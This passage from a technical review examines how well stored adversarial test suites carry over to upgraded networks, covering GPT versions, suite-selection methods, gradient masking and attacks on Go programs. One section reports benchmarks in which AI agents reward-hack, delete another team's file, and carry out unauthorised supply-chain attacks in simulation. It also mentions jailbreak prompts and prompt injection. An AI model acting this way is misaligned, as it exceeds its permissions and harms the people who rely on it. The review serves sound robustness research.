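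Phang and colleagues also found that stronger filters kept more examples on which human annotators had disagreed. This is a problem for any suite meant to last for years, because wrong labels may make up a growing share of the failures that remain. Bartolo and colleagues guarded against wrong labels by asking three more people to answer each test question. They dropped the questions whose marked answer nobody could reproduce, which were 12% of those written against BiDAF and 17% of those written against RoBERTa.

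### Language models replaced version by version

Companies replace their language models often, so these models should be useful for testing how long a frozen suite lasts. In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023) ran stored inputs on successive versions of OpenAI's GPT models, and later added Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Some inputs had altered instructions, such as random characters added at the end, while others had altered questions, such as a film review with "happy" changed to "jovial". Earlier researchers had developed these alterations on other language models, so an input didn't have to make any GPT version fail to be included in the suite.

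They measured the share of its clean accuracy that each version lost on the altered inputs. This is the same as the lower limit on the conditional transfer rate, except that the tests need not have fooled an older version. The next table gives results for altered instructions, in percent. The GPT-3.5 versions classified film reviews as positive or negative with no examples in the prompt, and the GPT-4 versions did an inference task with three.

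| Version | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with altered instructions | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 87.4 | 55.6 | 36 |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 18.9 | 3.8 | 80 |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 74.2 | 43.0 | 42 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 87.1 | 87.7 | −1 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 83.7 | 82.7 | 1 |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | 85.9 | 85.0 | 1 |
| GPT-4, April 2024 | 68.5 | 65.2 | 5 |

The November version of GPT-3.5 scored 18.9% on clean inputs, although guessing would get half the reviews right. Liu and colleagues found that it often ignored the required answer format, so much of its failure rate comes from not following instructions rather than from misreading the reviews. Some Llama and Qwen scores have the same problem.

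A raw failure rate can mislead here too. GPT-4's error rate on the altered inputs rose from 15.0% to 34.8% between January and April 2024, but the alterations account for little of that increase, because its error rate on clean inputs rose almost as much, from 14.1% to 31.5%.

The researchers conclude that new versions were not consistently more robust. They also reran prompts designed to get past the models' safeguards, and newer versions did not consistently resist those better. GPT-4o was released after the versions in the table, and its accuracy also fell on another inference task with altered instructions, from 88.9% in the first version to 83.0% in the third.

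The team repeated the classification tests on two models every week from late January 2024. GPT-3.5's scores shifted abruptly in mid-February, falling on three datasets and rising on another. According to OpenAI's release notes, this was because the name "gpt-3.5-turbo" switched from the June 2023 version to the January 2024 version on February 16. Rerunning a frozen suite can thus reveal that a provider has replaced a model without changing its name, even when the results can't show how the new model differs.

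### Why the cause is hard to identify

Image researchers can train two architectures on the same data and compare them, but nobody outside OpenAI can do this with GPT-3.5 because the company hasn't published each version's architecture or training data. A change in the failure rate between versions might come from a new architecture, more training text, different fine-tuning or a safety system around the model. Liu and colleagues suspect that new safety measures contributed to the November version's poor results, but they can't confirm this.

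Publishing the architecture only partly solves this. Meta and Alibaba release the weights of their models, so anyone can see how the design changed between versions. But the training data changed too, and outsiders can't retrain the old design on the new data. The new data may also contain some of the tests. Liu and colleagues think overlap with their test set is unlikely but acknowledge that it is hard to measure.

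One experiment kept the architecture fixed. A Qwen2 model with 7 billion parameters was fine-tuned on about 20,000 examples of safe behaviour and then given the classification tests again. Without examples in the prompt, its score on film reviews fell from 83.8% to 52.2%. On two inference tasks, its scores rose from 1.9% and 5.3% to about 17%. Training alone can therefore cause score changes as large as many of those between released versions.

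### Current tests on many models

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a more recent example of running the same benchmarks on one model after another. Researchers at the security company write the tests, run them on new releases and publish the results. By early December 2026, the tracker had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

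Cheating rates range from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models that share a name can also differ a lot. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, although their reports appeared within a week of each other. Both have closed weights, so outsiders can't tell whether the gap comes from size, design or training.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This removes one reason why a natural or human-written suite might stop working, but it also prevents outsiders from inspecting the labels or confirming that two models received identical items. The company also revises its tests. Its change log lists version 2.0 of a benchmark on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. Results from different versions of a benchmark shouldn't be combined into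 a single trend.

Tests of agents may not have fixed inputs. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Language models simulated the whole environment, including its responses to the agent's actions. Two agents could start from the same scenario and face different situations a few steps later, so their failures can't be matched case by case, as they can when two networks are tested on the same stored photograph.

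## Can old suites be selected, combined or renewed for a new network?

A team that has tested several networks has several stored suites, and a new network may share more weaknesses with some of the older networks than with others. Tambon and colleagues developed GIST, a method for picking the suites most likely to be useful. Four suites chosen this way exposed roughly 60% to 80% of the types of fault that a fresh search on the new network would find. For images, however, four suites picked at random did nearly as well.

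### The selection problem

Suppose a team has reference networks $R_1, \dots, R_n$, all trained on the same task, and a stored suite $T_{R_i}$ for each, built with the same test generator, $G$. The team then trains a new network, $O$. It could run $G$ on $O$ to produce a new suite, $T_O$, but it wants to avoid that work. It therefore looks for the stored suite, or combination of suites, from which it could learn most of what it would learn from $T_O$.

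Tambon and colleagues mainly compare suites by fault type. Let $A$ be the set of fault types that the fresh suite exposes in the new network, and $B$ the set that a stored suite exposes. The stored suite's fault-type coverage is

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|}$$

For example, a fresh suite might expose 20 fault types and a stored suite 15, with 8 in common. Coverage is then 8/20, or 40%. The stored suite's other 7 fault types are real faults in the new network, but they don't count towards coverage. Coverage can be high even when the transfer rate is low, as long as the failures are varied.

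Each fault type is a cluster of failing inputs. The researchers checked some of the clusters by retraining the network on 85% of one cluster, then testing it on the rest of that cluster and on other clusters. For fuzzed images, a retrained DenseNet scored 74% to 100% on the same cluster and 7% to 10% on other clusters, so the clusters seemed to need separate repairs. The separation was weaker for film reviews. A retrained RoBERTa scored 83% to 100% on the same cluster but up to 50% on others, perhaps because there are only two labels and almost any retraining can flip an answer to the right one.

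### How GIST chooses a suite

The team can't calculate coverage for a new network without the fresh suite it is trying to avoid building. GIST uses the similarity between networks as a stand-in, on the assumption that similar networks have similar faults. It first checks this assumption offline, using networks that already have suites:

1. Treat one reference network as if it were new, and its own suite as the fresh one.
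2. For every other reference network, calculate its similarity to the "new" network and the fault-type coverage of its suite.
3. Check whether the more similar networks have the suites with higher coverage.
4. Repeat with each reference network in the "new" role, and keep the similarity measure if it works for enough of them.

When a real new network arrives, the team calculates its similarity to each reference network and runs the suites of the closest ones. This online phase needs only the trained network and the shared training data.

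Step 3 uses Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. Across all pairs of stored suites, τ is the share that the similarity measure ranks in the right order minus the share it ranks in the wrong order. A τ of 0.44 means that 72% of pairs are in the right order, and a negative τ means that most are in the wrong order.

### Two measures of similarity

The researchers tried six similarity measures, and two were the most useful. Projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA) compares the networks' internal features. Both networks process the same training inputs, and the matrices $m_1$ and $m_2$ record their features just before the final classifier, with one row per input. The method uses weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ to combine each network's features into one value per input, $u = m_1 w_1$ and $v = m_2 w_2$. It chooses the weights that make the two combinations rise and fall together as closely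 as possible:

$$\rho = \max \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

It then finds further pairs of combinations, each independent of the earlier ones, and averages their correlations:

$$\mathrm{PWCCA} = \sum_i \frac{\alpha^{(i)}}{\sum_j \alpha^{(j)}}\,\rho^{(i)}$$

The weight $\alpha^{(i)}$ is larger for combinations that account for more of the first network's features. If one network has a single feature for fur and another spreads the same information over three features, PWCCA can still match the one to the three. The networks can also have different numbers of features, so PWCCA can compare different architectures.

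J-divergence compares outputs instead. For $N$ inputs, where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the two networks' label probabilities for input $i$, it is

$$J = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(p_i \Vert q_i) + \mathrm{KL}(q_i \Vert p_i)\Big]$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_k p_k \ln(p_k/q_k)$, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Suppose one network gives a review a 90% chance of being positive and another gives it 60%. Both label it positive, so counting disagreements would miss the difference, but the J-divergence for this review is 0.27. A lower J-divergence means the networks are more similar.

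### The experiments

Tambon and colleagues trained five image classifiers on CIFAR-10 (VGG-16, VGG-19, PreResNet20, PreResNet110 and a 100-layer DenseNet) and five language models on film reviews (Electra, XLNet, DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa). They trained each model with ten seeds, which produced 50 image networks and 50 text networks. They generated two suites for each image network, one with the fuzzer and one with the generative adversarial network (GAN), and one suite for each text network with the rewording program. Each generator started from the same inputs for every network, so that differences between suites would come mainly from the networks.

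When a network served as the new one, the researchers excluded all suites built on other copies of the same architecture. Each trial therefore involved a change of architecture and 40 candidate suites. Some changes were small, such as that between VGG-16 and VGG-19, which differ mostly in depth.

The suite from the most similar network covered about 20% to 45% of the fresh suite's fault types. With fuzzed tests and J-divergence, coverage averaged 46% for VGG-19 and 44% for VGG-16, but 30% to 34% for the other three networks. The VGGs may have done better because each had a closely related network among the references, though the two PreResNets are also related and did not show the same benefit.

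### Combining suites

Combining several suites can increase coverage if they don't all expose the same faults. Tambon and colleagues compared two rules for choosing which suites to combine. "Overall best first" takes the suites of the most similar networks, even if those are all copies of one architecture. "Each best first" takes the suite of the most similar copy of each architecture. "Overall best first" worked better for images, and "each best first" worked better for text. The next table shows the average of the five architectures' median coverage percentages, using the better rule for each generator.

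| Generator | Two selected suites | Two random suites | Four selected suites | Four random suites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer (images) | 56.5 | 52.2 | 75.7 | 73.6 |
| GAN (images) | 46.5 | 42.7 | 67.5 | 64.2 |
| Rewording program (text) | 54.6 | 44.0 | 75.6 | 69.5 |

Adding suites helps far more than selecting them carefully. With four fuzzed suites, selected suites covered 71.80% of DenseNet's fault types, compared with 68.97% for random ones. On PreResNet110, the random suites did slightly better, covering 71.87% compared with 71.69%. Selection is more useful when a team can run only two suites, especially on text.

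A selection rule can do worse than random choice. On text, four suites chosen by "overall best first" averaged 64.4%, about 5 points below random choice, and random choice won for all five architectures. Suites from different copies of the same language model tend to expose the same faults, so four suites from XLNets overlap, while a random four usually come from several architectures. The table's figures for selected suites slightly overstate what a team can expect, because they assume that the team already knows which rule to use. To find out, a team can test both rules on its own reference networks during the offline phase.

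### Where similarity fails

No similarity measure worked everywhere. The next table gives the range of median correlations with fault-type coverage across the five architectures.

| Generator | PWCCA | J-divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer | −0.22 to 0.55 | 0.25 to 0.50 |
| GAN | 0.25 to 0.48 | −0.12 to 0.26 |
| Rewording program | −0.03 to 0.54 | 0.45 to 0.63 |

The −0.22 is for PreResNet20. Suites from networks more similar to it by PWCCA tended to cover fewer fault types, and VGG suites were generally better for it than suites from its deeper relative, PreResNet110. For the single fuzzed suite selected with PWCCA, a median of 62% of the other suites would have covered more fault types. With J-divergence, the median was 53%. Neither measure did better than a random pick, although Tambon and colleagues conclude that selection always does.

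A measure with a poor correlation can still pick a good suite. Orthogonal Procrustes, which rotates one network's features to fit the other's, had a correlation of −0.07 for PreResNet20, yet only 11% of the other suites covered more than the one it picked. The correlation describes the ranking of all 40 suites, but the team needs only the top few to be good.

### What the missing fault types mean for safety

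Even four selected suites miss about 20% to 40% of the fault types that a fresh suite would expose. If a fresh search would find 50 types, the team would be unaware of 10 to 20 of them. These may be the ones that matter most in an upgrade, because the new design may have introduced the faults that a search on the new network finds but four suites from other architectures miss. Some will be missed only by chance, and the team can't tell which from the stored suites.

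Coverage also gives every fault type the same weight. For a network that reads road signs, a suite could cover 80% of the types and miss the one in which the network reads stop signs as speed limit signs. Even a suite with full coverage would only match the fault types found in one run of one generator. Transferred suites can still provide a quick first look or extra training data, but a safety check needs a fresh search.

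### Does transfer save time?

The online phase takes at most 30 seconds, plus the time to run the chosen tests. The offline phase is much slower, mainly because of the clustering. For fuzzed tests and fault types, it takes about 9,800 seconds in total. A fresh fuzzing run takes about 2,300 seconds on PreResNet20 and 8,000 on PreResNet110.

Tambon and colleagues combine time and coverage in an efficiency index:

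$$r = \frac{\text{coverage}}{\text{time for transfer} \,/\, \text{time for fresh generation}}$$

Transfer counts as worthwhile if $r$ is above 1. Suppose fresh generation takes 5,000 seconds per network and transfer achieves 72% coverage. For one new network, the offline phase takes almost twice as long as fresh generation, and $r$ is about 0.4. For four, it takes about half as long as generating fresh suites for all of them, and $r$ is about 1.5. The measured results followed this pattern. For fault types under fuzzing, transfer was not worthwhile for one new network but was for four, or for two if they were slow to attack. For text suites, transfer was worthwhile from two networks, because rewording reviews takes 12,000 to 14,000 seconds per network. GAN suites needed more new networks than fuzzed suites did for transfer to be worthwhile.

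This index is a poor guide for a safety check because it gives half the coverage in half the time the same score as full coverage in full time. The offline time also excludes the time needed to build the reference suites. Building 50 fuzzed suites at 2,000 to 8,000 seconds each takes 28 to 111 hours. A team with a long history of upgrades may already have many suites, but is unlikely to have ten retrained copies of every old network.

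Transferring old suites looks most attractive for very large networks. PreResNet1202 needs about ten times as much computation as PreResNet110, and fuzzing it from scratch took 40,000 seconds, or 11 hours. Four transferred suites recovered more than 70% of its fault types. Careful selection may not explain this result, since four random suites did about as well on PreResNet110.

A team can also skip selection and run every stored suite. In this study, that would mean 40,000 small images per generator, only four times the size of CIFAR-10's ordinary test set. Selection makes more sense when each test takes a lot of time or compute, or when a person has to review each failure.

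### Predicting the transfer rate

*The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* tries to predict the transfer rate, so that designers could estimate a new network's vulnerability by comparing it with existing ones. It covers 20 convolutional networks and measures their similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which checks whether two networks treat the same pairs of images as alike. A decision tree, which works through a series of yes-or-no splits, predicts the rate from the similarity score and each network's number of layers. The researchers trained it on a random 80% of the data and tested it on the rest.

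They counted a prediction as accurate if it came within one percentage point of the true rate. They also compared the tree's squared error with that of always guessing the average rate in the training data. Black-box attacks in the table are searches that use only a network's outputs.

| Attacks used to build the tests | Predictions within 1 point | Squared error compared with guessing the average |
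|---|---|---|
| Black-box, targeted | 96% | 99% lower |
| Black-box, untargeted | 74% | 95% lower |
| CW, targeted | 91% | 98% lower |
| CW, untargeted | 71% | 94% lower |
| White-box | 3–4% | 15–34% higher |
| PGD and FGSM only | 1–4% | 6–19% higher |

The tree is very accurate for black-box and CW attacks, but for PGD and FGSM, which developers often use to build suites, it is worse than guessing the average. This is partly because transfer rates for black-box and CW attacks hardly varied, with standard deviations of about 3 points. Low variation can't be the full explanation, because a tree trained on every attack with similarly steady rates was accurate only about a third of the time. The researchers looked for a pattern in the successful trees but found none.

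The random split may have made the task too easy. It divided pairs of networks, so most of the networks in the test pairs probably also appeared in the training pairs. The number of layers helps to identify a network, so the tree could have learned, for instance, that SqueezeNet is hard to fool. It would have no such data on a new architecture. A fairer test would remove every pair that includes a given network, train the tree on the rest and then predict the rates for that network.

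The transfer rates are also surprisingly high. Tests from CW and DeepFool fooled other networks 92% to 93% of the time, although these are minimum-change attacks, whose tests should transfer poorly. Direct attacks on the source networks succeeded only about 87% of the time on average. Many of the failures may have a cause other than the attacks, such as ordinary mistakes on these images, and the tree may partly be predicting those failures.

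Similarity alone did not reliably predict the transfer rate. The similarity scores ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, and the most similar pair, SqueezeNet and MNASNet, had one of the lowest transfer rates. Once a new network exists, the transfer rate can be measured directly by running the stored tests on it. Hwang and colleagues used such rates as their measure of similarity.

### Why neuron coverage is a poor substitute

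GIST can also select suites by neuron coverage, which took about 6 seconds to calculate, compared with 7,000 for fault types. In its basic form, neuron coverage is the share of a network's units that a suite activates above some threshold. Tambon and colleagues used a finer version that divides each unit's normal activation range into sections. Counting only tests that the new network failed, they measured how many of the fresh suite's sections a stored suite also reached. By this measure, transferring fuzzed suites was worthwhile even for a single new network.

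This form of neuron coverage is easier to compute than fault-type coverage, but the two can favour different suites. For PreResNet20 under fuzzing, PWCCA's median correlation was 0.36 with neuron coverage but −0.22 with fault-type coverage. A team that checked PWCCA against neuron coverage would have approved it and then tended to pick suites that exposed fewer types of fault.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) built 2,095 suites of 100 images each for six image classifiers and two networks that steer a car. To vary the suites' coverage, they added a term to the PGD and CW attacks that rewards changes which activate a layer's units more evenly, and gave it different weights. They then compared each suite's basic neuron coverage with the share of its tests that made the network fail.

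Of 64 correlations, covering every combination of network, attack and threshold, only two were strong and positive, and both came from the same digit classifier. Another 33 were negative. The average attack success rate fell from 65% without the extra term to 53% with its smallest weight and 35% with its largest. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural images and often pushed the network's answers towards particular labels.

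These results are good evidence against building tests to maximise neuron coverage. They are weaker evidence against using coverage to compare existing suites. The extra term competes with the attack's main goal of raising the loss, so the success rate may fall because of that competition rather than because of high coverage itself. Harel-Canada and colleagues say that they found a lack of correlation, not causation, and they don't call the measure useless.

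Other studies reach similar conclusions. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that raising coverage didn't make networks more robust. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the faults credited to high-coverage testing more likely came from the adversarial search that accompanied it. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) follows up earlier work in which a coverage-driven method was less effective than a gradient-based one.

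Neuron coverage is especially hard to interpret after a change of architecture, because the old and new networks have different units. In Harel-Canada and colleagues' experiments, unaltered digit images activated 61% of the units in a five-layer fully connected network but only 17% in a ten-layer one at the same threshold. A similar drop after an upgrade would therefore not indicate whether the suite had become worse at finding faults.

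### Generating tests for what has changed

A negative flip is a case that the old network handled correctly and the new one gets wrong, so a suite made up only of the old network's failures can't contain any. A search for negative flips has to use both versions. DRFuzz, a fuzzer presented in 2023, uses both to generate inputs that expose faults introduced between versions. Its diversity criterion steers the search towards many kinds of faulty behaviour. It also uses a GAN to keep the mutated inputs realistic, since a new network's error on an unrecognisable image is weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

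*DiffGAN* (2024) searches for images on which two networks disagree. An evolutionary algorithm selects inputs to a GAN's image generator, favoring those that make the networks' outputs diverge and keep the images varied. The paper tests the method on eight pairs of networks across two image datasets. The method is black-box, so it can compare a convolutional network with a transformer without matching their layers or gradients.

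When the old and new networks disagree on an image, the new one may have corrected an error, so someone has to label the image before it enters a suite. A search for disagreements also misses inputs that both networks get wrong in the same way, and these shared faults are the ones a frozen suite is best at finding.

### A practical order of work

1. Rerun the team's own frozen suite in full, along with the clean originals and the retrained copies of the old network. This is cheap, and it identifies the known failures that remain.
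2. Run every other stored suite too, if the team can afford it. Otherwise, pick suites from several architectures, and use a similarity measure only if it has beaten random choice on the team's existing networks.
3. Generate a fresh suite on the new network before any safety decision, and search separately for cases that the old version got right. Tambon and colleagues suggest using the transferred tests as a base and directing the new search at the fault types they miss, which would save some of the cost of starting from nothing.
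4. Archive the new tests with their clean originals, checked labels, attack settings and the exact weights of the source network. Keep the old tests that the new network passes, because a later architecture may fail them again. For PreResNet20, the most useful suites often came from the VGGs, an older family of networks.

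## Does passing the old suite mean the new version is more robust?

A new version can pass the old suite because it has become harder to fool, or because its weak directions have moved away from the ones the stored tests use. In the four-pixel example, new design B passed the stored test for the second reason and failed a fresh attack with the same budget. A fresh white-box attack on the new version helps tell the two cases apart.

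| Frozen suite | Fresh white-box attack | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Few failures | Few failures | The new version is harder to fool, provided the fresh attack was strong |
| Few failures | Many failures | The old tests no longer fit, but the new version is still vulnerable |
| Many failures | Many failures | Old weaknesses remain, perhaps alongside new ones |
| Many failures | Few failures | The fresh attack is too weak, or the old suite allows larger or different changes |

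The attack-resistant CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues is an example of few failures on the frozen suite and many under a fresh attack.

If the new version fails many tests in the frozen suite but few under a fresh attack, the team should suspect that the fresh attack is too weak. Anyone who can run a white-box attack can also run the stored tests, so a good fresh attack should succeed at least as often as the old suite on the same images and budget. The digit classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on one-step attacks made slightly more errors on the frozen suite than on the fresh one-step suite, a hint that the fresh attack was missing some inputs that would fool the model.

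Both kinds of test give only a lower limit on vulnerability. Take $n$ images that the new network labels correctly before any change. Let $F$ be the ones whose stored tests fool it, and $W$ the ones on which the fresh attack succeeds. If both use the same budget, the share of images that some allowed change could turn into an error, $V$, satisfies

$$V \ge \frac{|F \cup W|}{n}$$

If the stored tests fool the network on 75 of 1,000 images, and the fresh attack fools it on 600, including 65 of those 75, then at least 610 images (61%) are vulnerable. The other 390 may be safe, or both searches may have missed a change that would fool the network. An upper limit on the number of vulnerable images requires a mathematical proof, for each image counted as safe, that no allowed change can fool the network.

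### Attacking each version afresh

In *Impact of Architectural Modifications on Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*, Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues (2024) tested 14 published ImageNet networks from three convolutional families. They chose 1,000 images, one from each class, that all 14 networks labelled correctly. They then generated new FGSM, PGD and CW attacks for each network from its own gradients.

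| Network | Average attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 73.33 |
| Inception V4 | 48.57 |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 40.23 |
| MobileNet V2 | 97.63 |
| MobileNet V3 (small) | 92.27 |
| MobileNet V3 (large) | 91.10 |

Newer versions looked more robust in both these families. In the VGG family, deeper networks were harder to fool, but adding batch normalisation raised attack success rates by 0.6 to 3.9 points. Juraev and colleagues credit the improvements to components such as residual connections and, in MobileNet V3, modules that strengthen informative channels and suppress others. But they didn't change these components one at a time, and published networks usually also differ in how they were trained.

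The researchers never tested Inception V4 on the images that fooled Inception V3, so they did not measure transfer. The drop from 73% to 49% is compatible with V4 failing most of V3's tests or hardly any of them.

The low Inception figures may also come from weak attacks. None of these networks has any defence, and iterated attacks normally fool undefended networks almost every time. Benz and colleagues reduced an ordinary ResNet-50 to 0.5% accuracy with a perturbation budget of 1/255. Juraev and colleagues normally ran PGD with an ε of 0.01, or about 2.5/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. If their averages cover all three attacks, as they presumably do, an average of 40.23% means that PGD and CW had an average success rate of at most about 60%, even if FGSM always failed. That is very low for undefended networks.

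The paper doesn't report the number or size of the PGD steps, so it's hard to say what went wrong. A weak attack can also exaggerate a real difference. Su and colleagues found that fooling the deeper Inception networks took only slightly larger changes to an image, but an attack whose changes are barely large enough to fool V3 could still fail on many more images against those networks.

Juraev and colleagues also found that the average attack time rose from 1.91 seconds on Inception V3 to 3.50 on Inception-ResNet V2, which they count as further evidence of robustness. But Inception-ResNet V2 has about twice as many parameters and more than three times as many layers, so each gradient takes longer to compute. Their measure of visible noise differed little, at 0.00907 and 0.00976. Repeating the attacks with a larger budget and many more steps would be a better check of whether the gap between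 versions remains.

### Gradient masking

A fresh attack can also fail because of gradient masking, where the gradients don't point towards changes that would fool the network, even though such changes exist. Multiplying a network's final scores by 100 can cause this. If the scores for two labels are 5 and 3, the network gives the first label a probability of about 88%. If they are 500 and 300, the probability differs from 1 by about $10^{-87}$. A standard 32-bit number can't represent a difference that small, so the cross-entropy gradient becomes zero and FGSM leaves the image unchanged.

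Multiplying the scores doesn't change the label for any image, so the network is exactly as vulnerable as before. Its results on the old, frozen suite wouldn't change, so the team would still see many failures there, but a fresh FGSM attack would now cause few.

Other design choices can have a similar effect. Rounding each pixel to one of a few values gives a derivative of zero almost everywhere, and random changes to the input make the gradient different on each run. Juraev and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation may have made their VGGs easier to fool by masking gradients. This explanation is strange because masking usually makes gradient attacks less successful.

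An adaptive attack accounts for how the network works. For the network with multiplied scores, the attacker can divide the scores by 100 before computing the loss. For the network that rounds pixels, the attacker can calculate the gradient as if the rounding step weren't there.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recent defences and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their adaptive attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Two years later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 more defences whose designers had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks.

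AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, makes some of these checks routine. It runs four attacks and counts an image as a failure if any of them succeeds. One is a random search that uses no gradients, so masked gradients don't affect it. Another uses a loss built from ratios of score differences, so multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change the loss. AutoAttack is a good minimum standard, but its attacks are fixed and may miss a weakness that an adaptive attack would find.

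This problem persists in more recent work on image classifiers. *Position* (2025) describes a cycle in which researchers design a defence against one attack and others break it with a different one. For example, adversarial training countered one-step attacks, and researchers responded with iterated attacks. A frozen suite is even easier to defend against than a known attack, because its inputs never change.

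*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) applies one of the standard checks by increasing the number of attack steps from 10 to as many as 500 and using several loss functions. Two existing training methods, MART and UIAT, lost accuracy sharply as the number of steps grew, while the paper's own method, HICAT, lost less and remained more accurate than both after 200 steps. Ranking new versions by a short attack could therefore be misleading. But extra steps don't help when the gradient is exactly zero, so a good evaluation also needs an attack that doesn't use gradients.

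### Old and new attacks on Go programs

Research on the board game Go allows an unusually clear comparison of old and new attacks after a change of architecture. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary, a program trained only to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary was trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, but it won more than 97% of games, even when KataGo searched far enough ahead to play better than any human. Amateurs can beat the adversary, so it did not win by playing Go well.

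Go players capture stones by surrounding them. The adversary's main strategy, the cyclic attack, is to lead KataGo into forming a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's. KataGo wrongly treats the ring as safe, and the adversary surrounds and captures it. Unlike a stored image, a fixed adversary responds to its opponent's moves, but its strategy stays the same when KataGo changes, so it can be used much like a frozen suite.

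Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added positions from the cyclic attack to its training games. The researchers ran nine rounds of adversarial training, each time training KataGo to beat the latest adversary and then training the adversary to beat the new KataGo. They also trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network.

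The next table gives the share of games that older and newly trained adversaries won. "Visits" measure how much the defending program searches before each move, and more visits make it stronger.

| Defending version | Older adversary | Newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 65% (4,096 visits) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% (4,096 visits) | 75% (4,096 visits) |
| KataGo after nine rounds of training | Low single digits | 59% (4,096 visits) |
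| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512 visits) | 78% (65,536 visits) |

Each version resisted the older adversaries almost completely but often lost to a new one. The gap for the transformer is probably larger than it looks, because the new adversary faced an opponent that searched much further ahead. The new adversary beat the transformer with another version of the cyclic attack. If the team had tested only the original adversary, it might have concluded that the transformer had almost eliminated this weakness.

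The researchers created this adversary by continuing to train the original one against the transformer. This took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 to train the transformer. The new adversary also beat a similarly trained convolutional network, used as a control, so the weakness it found was not peculiar to transformers. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the convolutional design doesn't cause the cyclic weakness. They think self-play is a more likely cause, because a program that learns from games against itself may seldom meet such positions. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

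A system can pass old tests without a new architecture, as the May 2024 version of KataGo did. In February, its developer had added positions from two newer adversaries to the training games. One adversary used the cyclic attack, and its win rate fell from 65% against the December version to 3% against the May version. The other tricked KataGo into giving away two stones, and its win rate fell from 91% to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary for 293 GPU-days, compared with about 41,500 for all of KataGo's training. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

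It also beat the December version, so the May update had not introduced the weakness. Similarly, if a fresh attack works on an upgraded image classifier, running the same method on the old network helps show whether the upgrade caused the problem.

Defending against known attacks takes relatively little compute. Over the nine rounds of training, the defending side used 282 GPU-days and the attacking side 5,114, about 18 times as much. A pass on a frozen suite is therefore especially weak evidence of robustness if the developers have trained on that suite or on similar tests.

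The defences still helped. The original adversary had beaten an undefended KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits, well above the new adversaries' win rates. Against the final KataGo from the nine rounds, one adversary won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. Two others trained against the same program won 81% and 91% at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. Testing with a single new attack can therefore make a program look more robust than it is.

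### A fairer test of architecture, without a new attack

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) made a more closely controlled comparison in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. They trained two ten-block networks on the same million games between strong human players, for the same number of steps. One had only convolutional residual blocks, while the other, ResTNet, had seven residual blocks and three transformer blocks.

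Both networks then played the original cyclic adversary from 24 stored openings that already contained a ring, with 30 games per opening. The adversary beat the convolutional network in 70.44% of games and ResTNet in 23.91%. Since the training data was the same, this is good evidence that the architecture affected how well the old attack worked, although measuring the ordinary variation between training runs would require retrained copies.

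ResTNet also seemed to evaluate the stored positions better. Its mean squared error in predicting who would own each point on the board at the end of the game was 1.07, compared with 2.58 for the convolutional network. This makes it less likely that ResTNet won simply because its moves disrupted the adversary's routine.

But Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against ResTNet. The pure transformer lost only 2.5% of games to the original adversary but 78% to a new one, so ResTNet's lower loss rate doesn't show that it has become robust. The two studies also used different starting positions, so comparing the pure transformer's 2.5% with ResTNet's 23.91% doesn't show which design is safer.

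KataGo has since adopted transformers too. *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a post from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports much stronger analysis and fewer mistakes in complicated fights. We can't infer from these gains whether the cyclic weakness has gone, because in the experiments by Tseng and colleagues, both the transformer and the convolutional control became more vulnerable to the cyclic adversaries as training made them stronger players.

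### More robust on average, weaker on some images

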